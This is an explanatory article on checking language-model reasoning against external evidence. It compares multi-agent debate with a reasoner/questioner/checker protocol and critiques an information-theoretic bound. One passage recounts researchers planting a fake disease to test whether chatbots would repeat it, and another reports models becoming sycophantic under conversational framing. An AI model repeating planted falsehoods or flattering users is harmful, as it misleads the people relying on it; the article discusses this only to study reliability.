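# Grounding Language Model Reasoning in External Evidence with Separate Reasoning, Questioning and Checking Roles

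## Reasoning, evidence and the division of roles

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Most current models write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. Some of those steps may make claims that no source supports, even when the answer is right, so a reader who looks only at the answer will miss the problem. One family of remedies divides the work between roles. A Reasoner writes the steps and the answer, a Questioner turns the weak points into questions that a source can settle, and a Checker compares the reasoning with the source. A rule called the Gate then determines what may stay. Often the same model performs these roles under different instructions.

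### How a model writes reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Models that reason step by step generate text in the same way, but developers have trained them to write out explicit steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, calls such models "reasoning systems" and the written steps "chains of thought". It gives the example of a riddle whose answer is coffee beans. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model wrote down several candidates, compared them with the clues and favoured the correct one.

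Each written step becomes input for later steps, which is one way that writing out the reasoning can help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of what the steps say from the effect of computing for longer. They used short factual questions, which need little working out. When they replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with no reasoning, so extra computation alone accounts for part of the gain. Much of the rest came from related facts in the reasoning, which made it easier for the model to recall the right answer from its training. However, the model had generated those facts too, and some were false.

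Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace models' false statements to the way developers train and test them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate its training text. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but badly for birthdays, which don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training does not reliably remove these errors, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than an admission of ignorance. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if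 it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A wrong date in a chain of thought reads as smoothly as a right one, and the next steps will build on it. Other reasoning errors are faults of logic. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, distinguishes unsupported premises, which nothing in the available material backs, from invalid inferences, where the conclusion does not follow however good the premises are. Looking things up is a natural remedy for unsupported premises but does much less to prevent invalid inferences.

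The usual way to look things up is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and places the passages it finds in the model's input. This supplies facts that are too recent or too rare for the model to have learned, and it gives readers a specific text to check the reasoning against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access to external databases among the ways developers keep models current without repeating the first stage of training. However, retrieval does not change how the model generates text. The model can still ignore a passage, misread it or add details of its own, and the analysis by Kalai and colleagues applies to models with or without search. A person or a program therefore has to compare the finished reasoning with the passages.

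### Claims, evidence and two different scores

One question that Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019, but the correct answer is 2018.

The *evidence set* is the passages, records or data outside the model that are used to check claims. It is often written as *E* = {*e*₁, …, *e*ₘ}, where each *e* is a single passage. For the Pennington question, it might contain the Hall's list of inductees for each year.

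An *atomic claim* is a statement small enough to check on its own. "Pennington was a chemist who entered the Hall in 2018" contains two of them, since either half could be true without the other. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) asks that an atomic claim have a single subject and predicate, and that a reader be able to judge its truth without the other claims in the text. A sentence of the form "X because Y" has to be split into its components. If the components are only X and Y, the "because" is never checked, so an invalid inference can pass when X and Y each have support.

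A passage *entails* a claim when the claim must be true if the passage is. The Hall's 2018 list, which includes Pennington's name, entails that Pennington entered in 2018. A passage that only mentions Pennington as a member does not entail this, even though it is about the same person and uses most of the same words. A passage that does not entail a claim may contradict it or not address it. The difference matters later, because a contradicted claim is a mistake, while a claim the passage does not address may only need a better search.

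*Grounding* is the degree to which the evidence set supports the stated reasoning. In its simplest form, it is the fraction *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of atomic claims in the reasoning and *k* is the number that passages in *E* entail. If the passages support three of four claims, grounding is 0.75. *Accuracy* is how often the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. Shin calls grounding "faithfulness", but other researchers use that word for whether the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer.

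### When grounding and accuracy come apart

In chemistry, it is possible to detect when a model reaches the right answer through unsupported reasoning, because software can check a statement about a molecule against the molecule's structure. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, gave a specialised model called Chem-R verbal descriptions of molecules and asked for the structures. In one response, Chem-R returned the correct molecule after reasoning about its nitrogen atoms, even though the molecule contains no nitrogen.

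Such cases were common. Li and colleagues checked every functional group (a standard cluster of atoms, such as an amide) mentioned in the reasoning and counted it as fabricated if it did not appear in the input, the model's answer or the correct structure. Across 3,300 responses, 41% of the answers were exactly right, and 13% were exactly right but had at least one fabrication in the reasoning, so roughly 31% of the correct answers came with a fabrication. Most of the wrong answers had no detected fabrication, and the correlation between fabrication and correctness was close to zero.

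The separation is sometimes only partial. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning texts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time when all their facts were correct, and still did so 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. The gap shrank but remained when they compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question, so false facts did reduce accuracy in this test.

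One likely reason for the contrast is that Chem-R's answers depended very little on what its reasoning said about functional groups. Li and colleagues took 669 correct responses and replaced a correct group with a wrong one. Making the swap in the reasoning turned 34 answers wrong, compared with 276 when they made it in the original description. A high grounding score therefore means that a reader can trace the written reasoning to a source, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

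The opposite mismatch arises when the source itself is wrong. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease named bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the researchers put out information about it and chatbots began to present it as real. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström traces the idea to lectures for students on where the models' data comes from. Suppose a system's evidence set *E* consists of those planted documents, and the system carefully checks its reasoning against them. The documents would entail every claim. The answer, that bixonimania is a real condition, would be perfectly grounded but false, because a check against *E* is only as reliable as *E*.

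Experiments in this area often use three public collections of claims. SciFact pairs scientific claims written by experts with abstracts of research papers that support or refute them. FEVER consists of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often after altering the meaning, and labelled as supported, refuted or not enough information. AVeriTeC contains real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated and breaks each investigation into questions with answers from the web, which is similar to what a Questioner does. Accuracy on any of these collections may measure only the share of correct verdicts, even though two systems can reach the same verdict with very different support.

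### Free-form debate

Free-form debate, an earlier attempt to improve reasoning with several model instances, gives every instance the same role and requires no source. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in May 2023, gives the standard account of the procedure. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer a question independently. Each agent then receives the other agents' responses and is told to use them to update its answer. This exchange repeats for a set number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer is used; many later versions simply end with a vote.

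Du and colleagues show the process on a school math problem, which asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly found 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595 gems. The other reached 225 by trial and error. After seeing the correct solution, it corrected the number of rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, for a total of 560. In the third round it adopted 595.

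The results were good for the time. With three agents using the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic and from 77.0% to 85.0% on school mathematics. But about half of the improvement came without debate, since a majority vote among separate answers, with no discussion, reached 75.0% and 81.0%.

Later comparisons have been less favorable to debate. Three agents debating for two rounds make six model calls, so comparing their result with a single answer from one model is not a fair test. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems, including debate, and compared the systems with single models that drew several samples or worked within a similar budget. The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate and did worse in eight of the nine studies. *Can LLM Agents Really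 Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) observed one problem with debate in logic puzzles, where pressure from a majority kept agents from making independent corrections.

For factual questions, the more basic problem is that the debate procedure does not require agents to consult a source before changing or keeping an answer, although Du and colleagues note that developers can combine debate with retrieval. An agent that argues well can find the mistake in the gems problem because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. The Pennington question requires a list of inductees that it does not supply. If one agent writes 2018 and another 2019, a further round produces more text about the two dates but still no list.

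### Reason, ask, look up, check

The alternative is to consult external sources in each round of reasoning. The Reasoner writes a first answer with its steps. The Questioner asks about steps that look weak, the system searches for passages relevant to each question, and the Checker compares those passages with the Reasoner's answer. The Gate then keeps, qualifies, removes or sends back each claim. Claims that pass go into a verified record with their sources, and the next round starts from that record. The process ends when the Gate's stopping condition is met or the round limit is reached. Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), Shin's proposed protocol, is the fullest statement of this design. Chain-of-Verification, an earlier related method, has a model draft an answer, write questions about the draft and answer them separately.

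What distinguishes the roles is what goes in and what comes out:

| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | The question or claim, usually with some or all of the evidence set | Written reasoning and an answer |
| Questioner | The reasoning, and in some systems the evidence set | Sub-questions about weak points, each answerable from evidence |
| Checker | A sub-question or claim, and the evidence set | An answer with its passage, and a report: supported, contradicted or not covered |

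Suppose the Reasoner gives the wrong year, 2019, for Pennington's induction. The Questioner should ask which year's list of inductees includes Pennington. Asking whether the Reasoner is sure would be useless, since more text from the same model would count as a reply. The Checker receives the Questioner's question and the lists, finds the name under 2018, and returns the year, the passage and a report that the passage contradicts the claim. The Gate removes 2019. The record gains one entry, 2018 with its source, and the Reasoner's next answer must be consistent with it.

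Designs differ in how they divide the roles. In EGSR, the Reasoner, which Shin calls the Debater, has the evidence from the start. The Questioner must tie every sub-question to at least one relevant passage, and the Checker also does the Gate's work. Other systems keep the Gate as a separate rule so that a developer can make it stricter without changing the Checker.

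## One complete protocol, step by step

EGSR takes a claim and an evidence set, and returns a verdict on the claim with the reasoning behind it. Shin describes the procedure in the main text, in a formal algorithm, and in an appendix on the implementation. The three descriptions differ on who answers the sub-questions and what happens to the answers. The main text explains the roles most fully, and it is easiest to follow through an example.

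### An invented example

The claim in this example is "Drug X halves the risk of stroke in adults over 60". The drug and its only trial are fictional. The participants were between 50 and 70 years old. Those who took the drug had 40 strokes per 1,000 people, and those who did not had 60. The trial's report does not break down the results by age. The evidence set contains two passages from the report, one about the participants and one about the stroke rates.

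The Reasoner receives the claim and the evidence, and might write this:

> In a trial of older adults, people who took Drug X had 40 strokes per 1,000, compared with 60 for people who did not. The drug therefore cut the risk by about half. Since the participants were older adults, the result holds for people over 60. Verdict: supported.

The Questioner reads this draft and looks for statements that are vague, weakly grounded or possibly unsupported. The stroke rates are copied correctly, but the two sentences after them go further than the passages do. The Questioner might therefore ask, naming a relevant passage each time:

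1. By what fraction did the stroke rates with and without the drug differ? (Passage on stroke rates.)
2. What were the stroke rates among participants over 60? (Passage on participants.)

In the main text's version, the Checker goes back to the evidence to answer both questions. The drug group had 40 strokes per 1,000 and the other group had 60, so the drug group's rate was one third lower. Half the rate would have been 30. The Checker finds no figure for the second question, because the report gives a single result for everyone between 50 and 70.

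Acting as the Gate, the Checker then decides what happens to each statement:

| Statement in the draft | What the Checker found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 strokes per 1,000 with the drug, 60 without | The passage gives these rates | Keep |
| The drug cut the risk by about half | The reduction was one third | Remove, and add the correct figure |
| The result holds for people over 60 | No figure for this group | Qualify |

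The text that goes forward is:

> In the only trial, which covered adults between 50 and 70, people who took Drug X had 40 strokes per 1,000, compared with 60 for people who did not. This is a reduction of one third. The trial gives no separate figure for people over 60.

Shin specifies that the system creates this new text by combining the old reasoning with the verified answers, without asking the Reasoner to argue freely again. A fresh attempt could introduce new unsupported statements or bring back old ones. Shin does not specify what does the combining. If a language model edits the text, it can also introduce errors, which the next round would have to find.

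The verdict also has to change to "not enough information" rather than "refuted", because the trial can't rule out the claim. Suppose half the people in each group were over 60. Without the drug, the over-60s might have had 80 strokes per 1,000 and the younger participants 40, for an average of 60. With the drug, both might have had 40. The overall reduction would still be one third, but the drug would have halved the risk for people over 60, as claimed. A system that asked only about the size of the reduction would probably have missed this and called the claim false.

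### The formal algorithm

In plain language, the algorithm in Shin's paper is:

```
Input: a claim, the evidence set E, a maximum number of rounds T,
       and a threshold τ

Reasoner writes the first reasoning
For each round, up to T:
    Questioner reads the latest reasoning and writes sub-questions
    Reasoner answers each sub-question
    Checker scores each answer against E
    If the lowest score is at least τ, stop
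Return the reasoning, annotated with the results of the checks
```

Here the Reasoner answers the sub-questions, and the Checker only grades the answers. One advantage is that the Checker can catch a passage the Reasoner has misread. In the main text, the Checker both writes and accepts the answers, so no other role can catch its misreadings. The disadvantage is that the Reasoner is answering questions about its own draft. If it has already written "about half", it may well write "about half" again, and the correction then depends entirely on the grading.

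A bigger problem is that no step in the algorithm updates the reasoning. The Questioner is supposed to read the latest version in each round, but the only version is the Reasoner's first draft. Taken literally, the algorithm returns that draft with some scores attached. In the stroke example, the reader would still see the claim that the drug cut the risk by about half.

The fix is a line that removes or qualifies the unsupported statements and adds the verified answers, as the main text describes. This line has to come before the stopping test. Otherwise the loop could end before adding the answers from its last round, and a run that stopped after one round would leave the text unchanged.

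The stopping test can also end the loop too early, because it checks the answers to the sub-questions and not the statements in the draft. Suppose the Questioner had asked only about the size of the reduction, and the Reasoner had correctly answered "one third". The passage supports that answer, so the loop would stop, even though the answer shows that the draft is wrong and should be revised.

The opposite can happen with the question about people over 60. The correct answer is that the trial gives no figure for them, but no single passage entails this, because it depends on what all the passages leave out. A Checker that looks for a passage entailing each answer would therefore score the correct answer as unsupported. Elsewhere in the paper, Shin defines the result of this kind of check as either 0 or 1, so with any threshold above 0, a single failed answer keeps the loop going. The loop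 would then run to the round limit, even though the Reasoner had nothing left to correct in that answer.

### The implementation

The appendix is the only one of the three accounts that gives settings and reports how runs ended, so it probably describes the program that Shin ran. It works differently again:

```
For each iteration, up to 3:
    Write one question, using the next of six question types
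    Retrieve the five most relevant passages from E
    Score whether the evidence is sufficient
    Answer the question from those five passages alone
    Update the verdict, using the previous verdict, the new answer
        and the sufficiency score
    Stop if at least two of these hold:
        the sufficiency score is at least 0.75
        the verdict is stable
        the confidence gap is above 0.20
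```

The answering step is the most distinctive part. The model that writes the answer receives the question and the five passages, but not the original claim or any of the earlier reasoning. Shin calls this Hypothesis-Free Socratic Verification. In the stroke example, the model would find the rates of 40 and 60 and calculate a reduction of one third, without being influenced by the claim that the drug halved the risk. This only works if the question is neutral, because a question like "Did the drug halve the risk?" would reveal the claim.

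Asking one question at a time makes the order of the questions important. The six types come from the tradition of Socratic questioning, a teaching method in which the teacher asks questions to expose weak points in a student's thinking. Shin names the types without giving examples, so the questions here are illustrations based on the invented trial:

| Type | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Clarification | How did the trial measure the risk of stroke? |
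| Assumption-probing | What were the stroke rates among participants over 60? |
| Evidence-demanding | By what fraction did the stroke rates with and without the drug differ? |
| Counter-example-seeking | Was there a group of participants in which strokes did not fall? |
| Implication-exploring | How many strokes per 1,000 people would the drug prevent? |
| Meta-evaluation | Which questions about the drug can a single trial not answer? |

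With a limit of three iterations, each claim gets at most three questions. If the cycle starts at the top of the list for each claim, the last three types are never used. Shin does not specify the starting point.

Shin reports that 90% of runs stop after one iteration, so most ask only the first question. That could easily lead to a mistake on the stroke claim. If the first question asked for clarification, the answer would be that the trial counted strokes per 1,000 people, which is true and gives no reason to doubt the draft. If the first question was about the size of the reduction, the verdict might change to "refuted" and the run might end before the Questioner asked about age. The main text's version avoids this problem because the Questioner can ask several sub-questions in the same round. Shin also tested a variant of EGSR that generates its sub-questions in parallel, which should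 help for the same reason.

Shin takes the 90% figure as a sign that one pass through the evidence is usually enough, but it could also mean that the stopping rule is too easy to satisfy. One reason to suspect the rule is that only one of its three criteria is about evidence. The other two concern the verdict, so a system that is confident and keeps the same verdict can stop with a very low sufficiency score. The formal algorithm would not allow this, because it requires every answer to pass the check against the evidence.

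It is also unclear how the criteria work, because Shin gives no formula for the sufficiency score or the confidence gap. The confidence gap is presumably the difference between the model's confidence in its preferred verdict and in the next most likely one. The sufficiency score could measure whether the evidence is enough to answer a question or enough to judge the claim. The two passages about Drug X are enough to answer the question about the size of the reduction, but not to judge the claim, since they contain no figure for people over 60. A score based on the question would therefore let the run stop early, while one based on the claim should keep it going.

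"Stable" is also ambiguous. After one iteration, the only earlier verdict to compare with is the one in the Reasoner's first draft. If that comparison counts, an answer that keeps the first verdict already meets one of the two criteria needed. If it doesn't, every run that stopped after one iteration must have met the other two. The code, promised for release once the paper is accepted, should settle these points.

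The implementation also differs from the main text in what it carries from one iteration to the next. In a proof elsewhere in the appendix, Shin describes a running verdict and a collection of questions, retrieved passages and answers, which each iteration adds to without removing anything. That suits the mathematical argument for EGSR, which relies on the output never losing information about the evidence. But in the main text, the Gate removes unsupported statements. Under the appendix's rule, "the drug cut the risk by about half" could stay in the output next to the answer that contradicts it. This might not matter to a reader who wants only the verdict, but it is a serious difference for anyone who wants to use the reasoning, because they would have to work out which sentences still stand.

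Finally, the appendix contradicts itself about retrieval. According to the implementation description, the system retrieves five passages for every question, and Shin writes in the discussion of limitations that EGSR retrieved passages from SciFact's collection of abstracts while it ran. Yet the same discussion lists feeding retrieved evidence into the verification step as future work. The difference would matter if the collection contained a second trial of Drug X covering only people over 60. A system that searches for each question could find that trial when it asked about this age group, while one that only rereads its original passages would have to report that no figure exists.

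### What a debate round would pass on

Suppose instead that two agents have read the trial's passages and debate the claim about Drug X. Agent A writes the same draft as the Reasoner in the example and concludes that the claim is supported. Agent B notices that the reduction was one third and concludes that the claim is false, but neither agent considers the age range.

In the next round, each agent receives the other's whole answer and a prompt to reconsider. One prompt that Du and colleagues used reads "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". Agent A now has its own argument and B's, with no indication of which sentences a passage supports. It may well accept B's correction, and the two would then agree on "refuted" even though the evidence is not enough to refute the claim. B might also give way to A. Du and colleagues found their agents fairly "agreeable",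 and got longer debates and better final answers from prompts that made the agents more stubborn.

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, write the standard update as

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *U*(*q*, *x*ᵢ(*t*), *X*₋ᵢ(*t*)).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s response in round *t*, *q* is the question, *X*₋ᵢ(*t*) is the set of responses from the other agents, and *U* is the step that produces the new response. The formula has no separate term for evidence and no term for the result of a check. Bao and colleagues object that agents can see each other's answers but don't have to respond to any particular claim in them.

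Their remedy, TrueMAD, does part of what a Questioner does. Before the agents revise their answers, each one writes advice to every other agent about that agent's reasoning. It can support a step, object to it, refine it or ask about it. Four agents therefore write 12 pieces of advice before each revision. In tests with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and questions about common misconceptions, TrueMAD raised the accuracy of the agents' answers by an average of 3.62 percentage points over standard debate. So aiming comments at a specific piece of reasoning seems to help even without a source. In the stroke example, B could use its advice to ask A where the figure for people over 60 came from, but A could ignore the question or answer it with another argument.

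Shin attributes debaters' tendency to give way partly to framing. A debate prompt asks an agent to argue with its peers, whereas EGSR's prompts ask for a judgment about evidence. Shin cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that a conversational framing makes models 3.4 times as sycophantic (prone to agreeing with whoever they are talking to) as an evaluative one. This is a reason to expect the Checker to hold its position better than a debater would, although the finding comes from exchanges between a model and a user, not from debates between models.

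Debating agents can still consult the evidence, because the formula includes the question *q* in every round and a developer can put the trial's passages in it. In the debates in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent also keeps its accumulated dialogue history and receives the others' latest responses. An agent in such a debate could reread the passage on participants, notice that it gives no figure for people over 60, and write the same text that EGSR's Gate would send forward, but the other agents would receive its correction as one more opinion.

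## Why argument alone adds no evidence

If agents debate the claim about Drug X without going back to the trial's report, they can use only the details of it that earlier messages included. Shin turns this observation into a mathematical bound using information theory, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality behind the bound is sound, but it applies to fewer debates than Shin suggests, and the quantity it limits is not the same as grounding.

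### Information from one round to the next

Suppose a reader sees only a system's output *O* and has to guess which evidence set *E* the system received. The reader's uncertainty beforehand is the entropy *H*(*E*), measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. After reading the output, the reader still has some uncertainty, *H*(*E* | *O*). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

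*I*(*E*; *O*) = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E* | *O*).

The mutual information between the evidence and the output is zero if the output reveals nothing about the evidence, and it equals the evidence's entropy, *H*(*E*), if the reader can reconstruct the evidence exactly. It averages over all the evidence sets the system might have received, so it describes a procedure rather than a single run.

Now let *O*ᵗ be everything the agents produced in round *t*, and suppose they write round *t*+1 from *O*ᵗ alone, perhaps with some randomness. The evidence can then affect the new round only through the old one. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it *E* → *O*ᵗ → *O*ᵗ⁺¹. The data processing inequality states that in such a chain

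*I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ).

The proof takes two lines. There are two ways to split the information that both rounds together carry about *E*:

*I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ) + *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹ | *O*ᵗ) = *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹) + *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ | *O*ᵗ⁺¹).

The second term on the left is what the new round adds for a reader who already has the old one. In a Markov chain it is zero, which leaves

*I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹) = *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ) − *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ | *O*ᵗ⁺¹).

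The loss is therefore the information that the old round would still add for someone who has only the new one. This loss can be zero but never negative.

Shin sets four conditions under which a debate, or any other multi-round procedure, obeys the bound:

1. Every step uses the same model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).
2. The system supplies the evidence once, at the start.
3. Each round depends only on the previous round and the parameters.
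4. The procedure combines the agents' outputs symmetrically.

This list is longer than the mathematics requires. The inequality holds as long as the evidence enters once and each round depends only on the one before. The agents need not be copies of one model, and Shin accepts that a debate between GPT-4 and Claude could not contain more information than its first round. The agents also need not be treated symmetrically, because a chair who favours one agent is still only processing what the agents wrote.

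The bound also leaves out information a model learned in training. If the trial's report was in the training data, an agent might restore a detail that the debate had dropped. That detail would not count as information from *E*, because the inequality describes how the output changes with the evidence while the parameters stay fixed.

### One bit of evidence

Let *E* be a fair bit, such as whether a passage supports a claim (1) or contradicts it (0). An agent reads the passage and gets the bit wrong 10% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits, so the agent's reading provides 0.531 bits of information about *E*.

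A second agent then copies the first agent's output without looking at the passage, and also makes a mistake 10% of the time. The copy is right in 82% of cases, made up of the 81% where both steps were right and the 1% where the second mistake reversed the first. The information falls to 0.320 bits. Corrections like those in the 1% are why an individual debate can end closer to its evidence than it began, even though the average gets worse.

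If the second agent instead reads the passage itself, with an independent 10% error rate, and the system keeps both readings, the information rises to 0.742 bits. The readings agree 82% of the time and are then right in 98.8% of cases, but when they disagree they provide no information about the answer.

The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table:

| What the system keeps | Information about *E* (bits) | Best guess is right |
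|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.531 | 90% |
| Copy of the first reading | 0.320 | 82% |
| First reading and its copy | 0.531 | 90% |
| Two independent readings | 0.742 | 90% |
| Three independent readings | 0.862 | 97.2% |
| Majority verdict of three independent readings | 0.816 | 97.2% |

The second reading adds information because a disagreement between the two readings is a reason to distrust the answer. It doesn't make the best guess any more accurate, because there is no way to choose between the readings when they disagree. A Gate could use the disagreement to send the claim back for a third reading.

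### Adding evidence, and reducing it to a vote

Shin's companion result covers systems that keep their old output and add to it. If *O*ᵗ⁺¹ = (*O*ᵗ, *A*), where the system draws *A* afresh from *E*, then

*I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹) = *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ) + *I*(*E*; *A* | *O*ᵗ) ≥ *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ).

In the one-bit example, *A* is the second reading and the gain is 0.211 bits. Combining *A* with the old output gives at least as much information as the old output alone, wherever *A* comes from. Even adding irrelevant text would not reduce the information. Fresh access to the evidence makes an actual increase possible.

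Shin also gives a limit for votes that output only the winning verdict. With *K* possible verdicts, the output can carry at most log₂ *K* bits about the evidence. For three verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information), that is 1.585 bits, however much evidence there is. A full tally of three agents' votes has ten possible results, so it could carry up to 3.32 bits.

A one-word verdict from EGSR would have the same limit, so it is not specific to debate. Shin links the limit to the near-zero grounding scores of majority-vote debate, but a simpler explanation is that a bare verdict contains no reasoning, and so no claims to compare with the passages. A vote can still be a good way to choose an answer even though it loses information. In the table, the majority verdict hides whether the three readings were unanimous, but it is right 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single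 reading.

A step that turns different inputs into the same output (a non-injective step) can't be undone, but it doesn't always lose information about the evidence. Shin's further claim that it always does is too strong. Suppose two drafts differ only in that one has "a third lower" and the other "lower by a third", and the choice of wording has nothing to do with the evidence. A step that merges them is non-injective, but the loss *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ | *O*ᵗ⁺¹) is zero. Shin's own formula for the loss also gives zero here. In practice, though, votes and summaries usually discard something that matters. If the agents debating Drug X voted "refuted", the result would contain neither the stroke rates nor the age range.

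### Belief in the right answer

The data processing inequality concerns evidence, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reaches a parallel conclusion about accuracy. In the paper's model, debate does not change any agent's expected belief in the right answer.

Each agent in this model assigns a positive weight to every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it picks its response at random with those probabilities. It then adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent it can see, including itself, that gave that answer.

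Suppose three identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, 1.8 of their three responses will be right. The expected new weight on the right answer is 4.8 out of a total of 8, which is 0.6 again. Individual debates do move. If all three happen to answer correctly, belief rises to 0.75, and if all three are wrong it falls to 0.375. In general, with belief *p*, total weight *S* and *n* visible responses, the expected new belief is

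(*pS* + *pn*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

The step from *n* responses to *pn* right ones assumes that the average belief among the agents an agent sees equals its own. Identical agents that all see one another satisfy this assumption, but agents arranged in a line or a ring, which see only their neighbours, may not. Choi and colleagues also tested the prediction on real models and describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat over five rounds. This was true of agents running Qwen2.5-7B on professional medicine questions, with 80.2% accuracy in both the first and the fifth round. But the same model fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, and Llama 3.1-8B rose from 63.4% to 69.8% on arithmetic between the first two rounds. The martingale is therefore a reasonable first approximation,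 but real debates can depart from it.

A more basic objection is that the agents in the model count answers and ignore arguments. A flawless derivation adds 1 to an answer's weight, and so does a guess. Since the point of debating is that good arguments should count for more, the model leaves out the very mechanism that might make debate work. Several later analyses put it back in some form:

- Hu and colleagues, whose theorem *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets beside the martingale result, treat debate as Bayesian inference about an underlying concept and derive conditions under which it beats a majority vote.
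- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) lets agents report their confidence. If confidence goes up with correctness, the expected belief in the right answer rises.
- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion, which has the same effect if the critique favours the right answer.

These results are compatible with the martingale and show what debate needs for belief in the right answer to rise on average. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this requirement most precisely in *When Debate Helps*. They give each answer extra weight according to how well it stands up to verification. Belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than its existing share of the total. In the example with a belief of 0.6, the right answer would need more than 60% of the extra weight, so merely favouring it over the wrong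 one would not be enough. In their tests, debate between copies of Qwen2.5-3B showed no upward drift, while debate with the newer Qwen3-4B persistently improved on a vote.

Choi and colleagues measured how much a signal about which answers are correct could improve debate. They let any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. This method requires an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. A Checker that compares answers with a source could supply a weaker signal, if the source is reliable and the Checker reads it correctly.

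### Debates that keep their evidence

The data processing bound doesn't apply to a debate whose prompts include the evidence in every round, because each round then gets the evidence directly. Shin states this exception, but such debates are common. For example, the prompt Choi and colleagues used repeats the whole question, including any passages in it, in every round.

The bound is also hard to apply to DebateCV, a system for checking claims. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) assign one debater to defend the claim and another to attack it, and give both the same evidence. A moderator summarises each round and ends the debate when the arguments stop changing. One of their motivating cases is the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. An existing single-model system rejected it because of a 2008 figure of 36%, even though its search had also found a newer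 source with the 52% figure. A debater with both sources in its prompt could point to the newer one. Shin uses DebateCV as the main example of debate that keeps its accuracy but loses its grounding. The bound cannot explain that loss unless Shin's version withheld the evidence after the first round.

A transcript that only grows also keeps all its evidence, even if nobody supplies it again. In the table, the copy alone carries 0.320 bits, but the first reading and the copy together still carry 0.531. A chain of thought normally works this way, since the prompt and all earlier steps stay in the model's input. Shin predicts that models with longer internal reasoning will lose more of their evidence, but the bound supports this only for systems that discard or summarise earlier text.

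The best defence of Shin's argument is that a model can have a passage in its prompt and not use it. Models often overlook relevant text in long inputs. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, represent this as a degraded input, with some of the text deleted, masked or buried in distractions. If a debater ignores the passage about the trial's participants, the passage may as well be missing from the debate. A required check helps because it makes some step of the procedure compare the claim with the passage. But this defence is a claim about how models behave, so the inequality alone doesn't establish it. It needs experiments, such as Shin's measurements of declining grounding over debate rounds.

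### Removing claims

The recovery result also has a gap, because it requires the new state to contain the old one, while the Gate in the main version of EGSR removes unsupported statements.

Removing a false statement can even reduce the information about the evidence. In the stroke example, the Gate deletes "the drug cut the risk by about half". The sentence is wrong, but the Reasoner would probably not have written it if the trial had found equal stroke rates in both groups, so its presence gives some information about the passages. Here the correct figure, one third, adds more information than the deletion removes, but the result does not guarantee that this will always happen.

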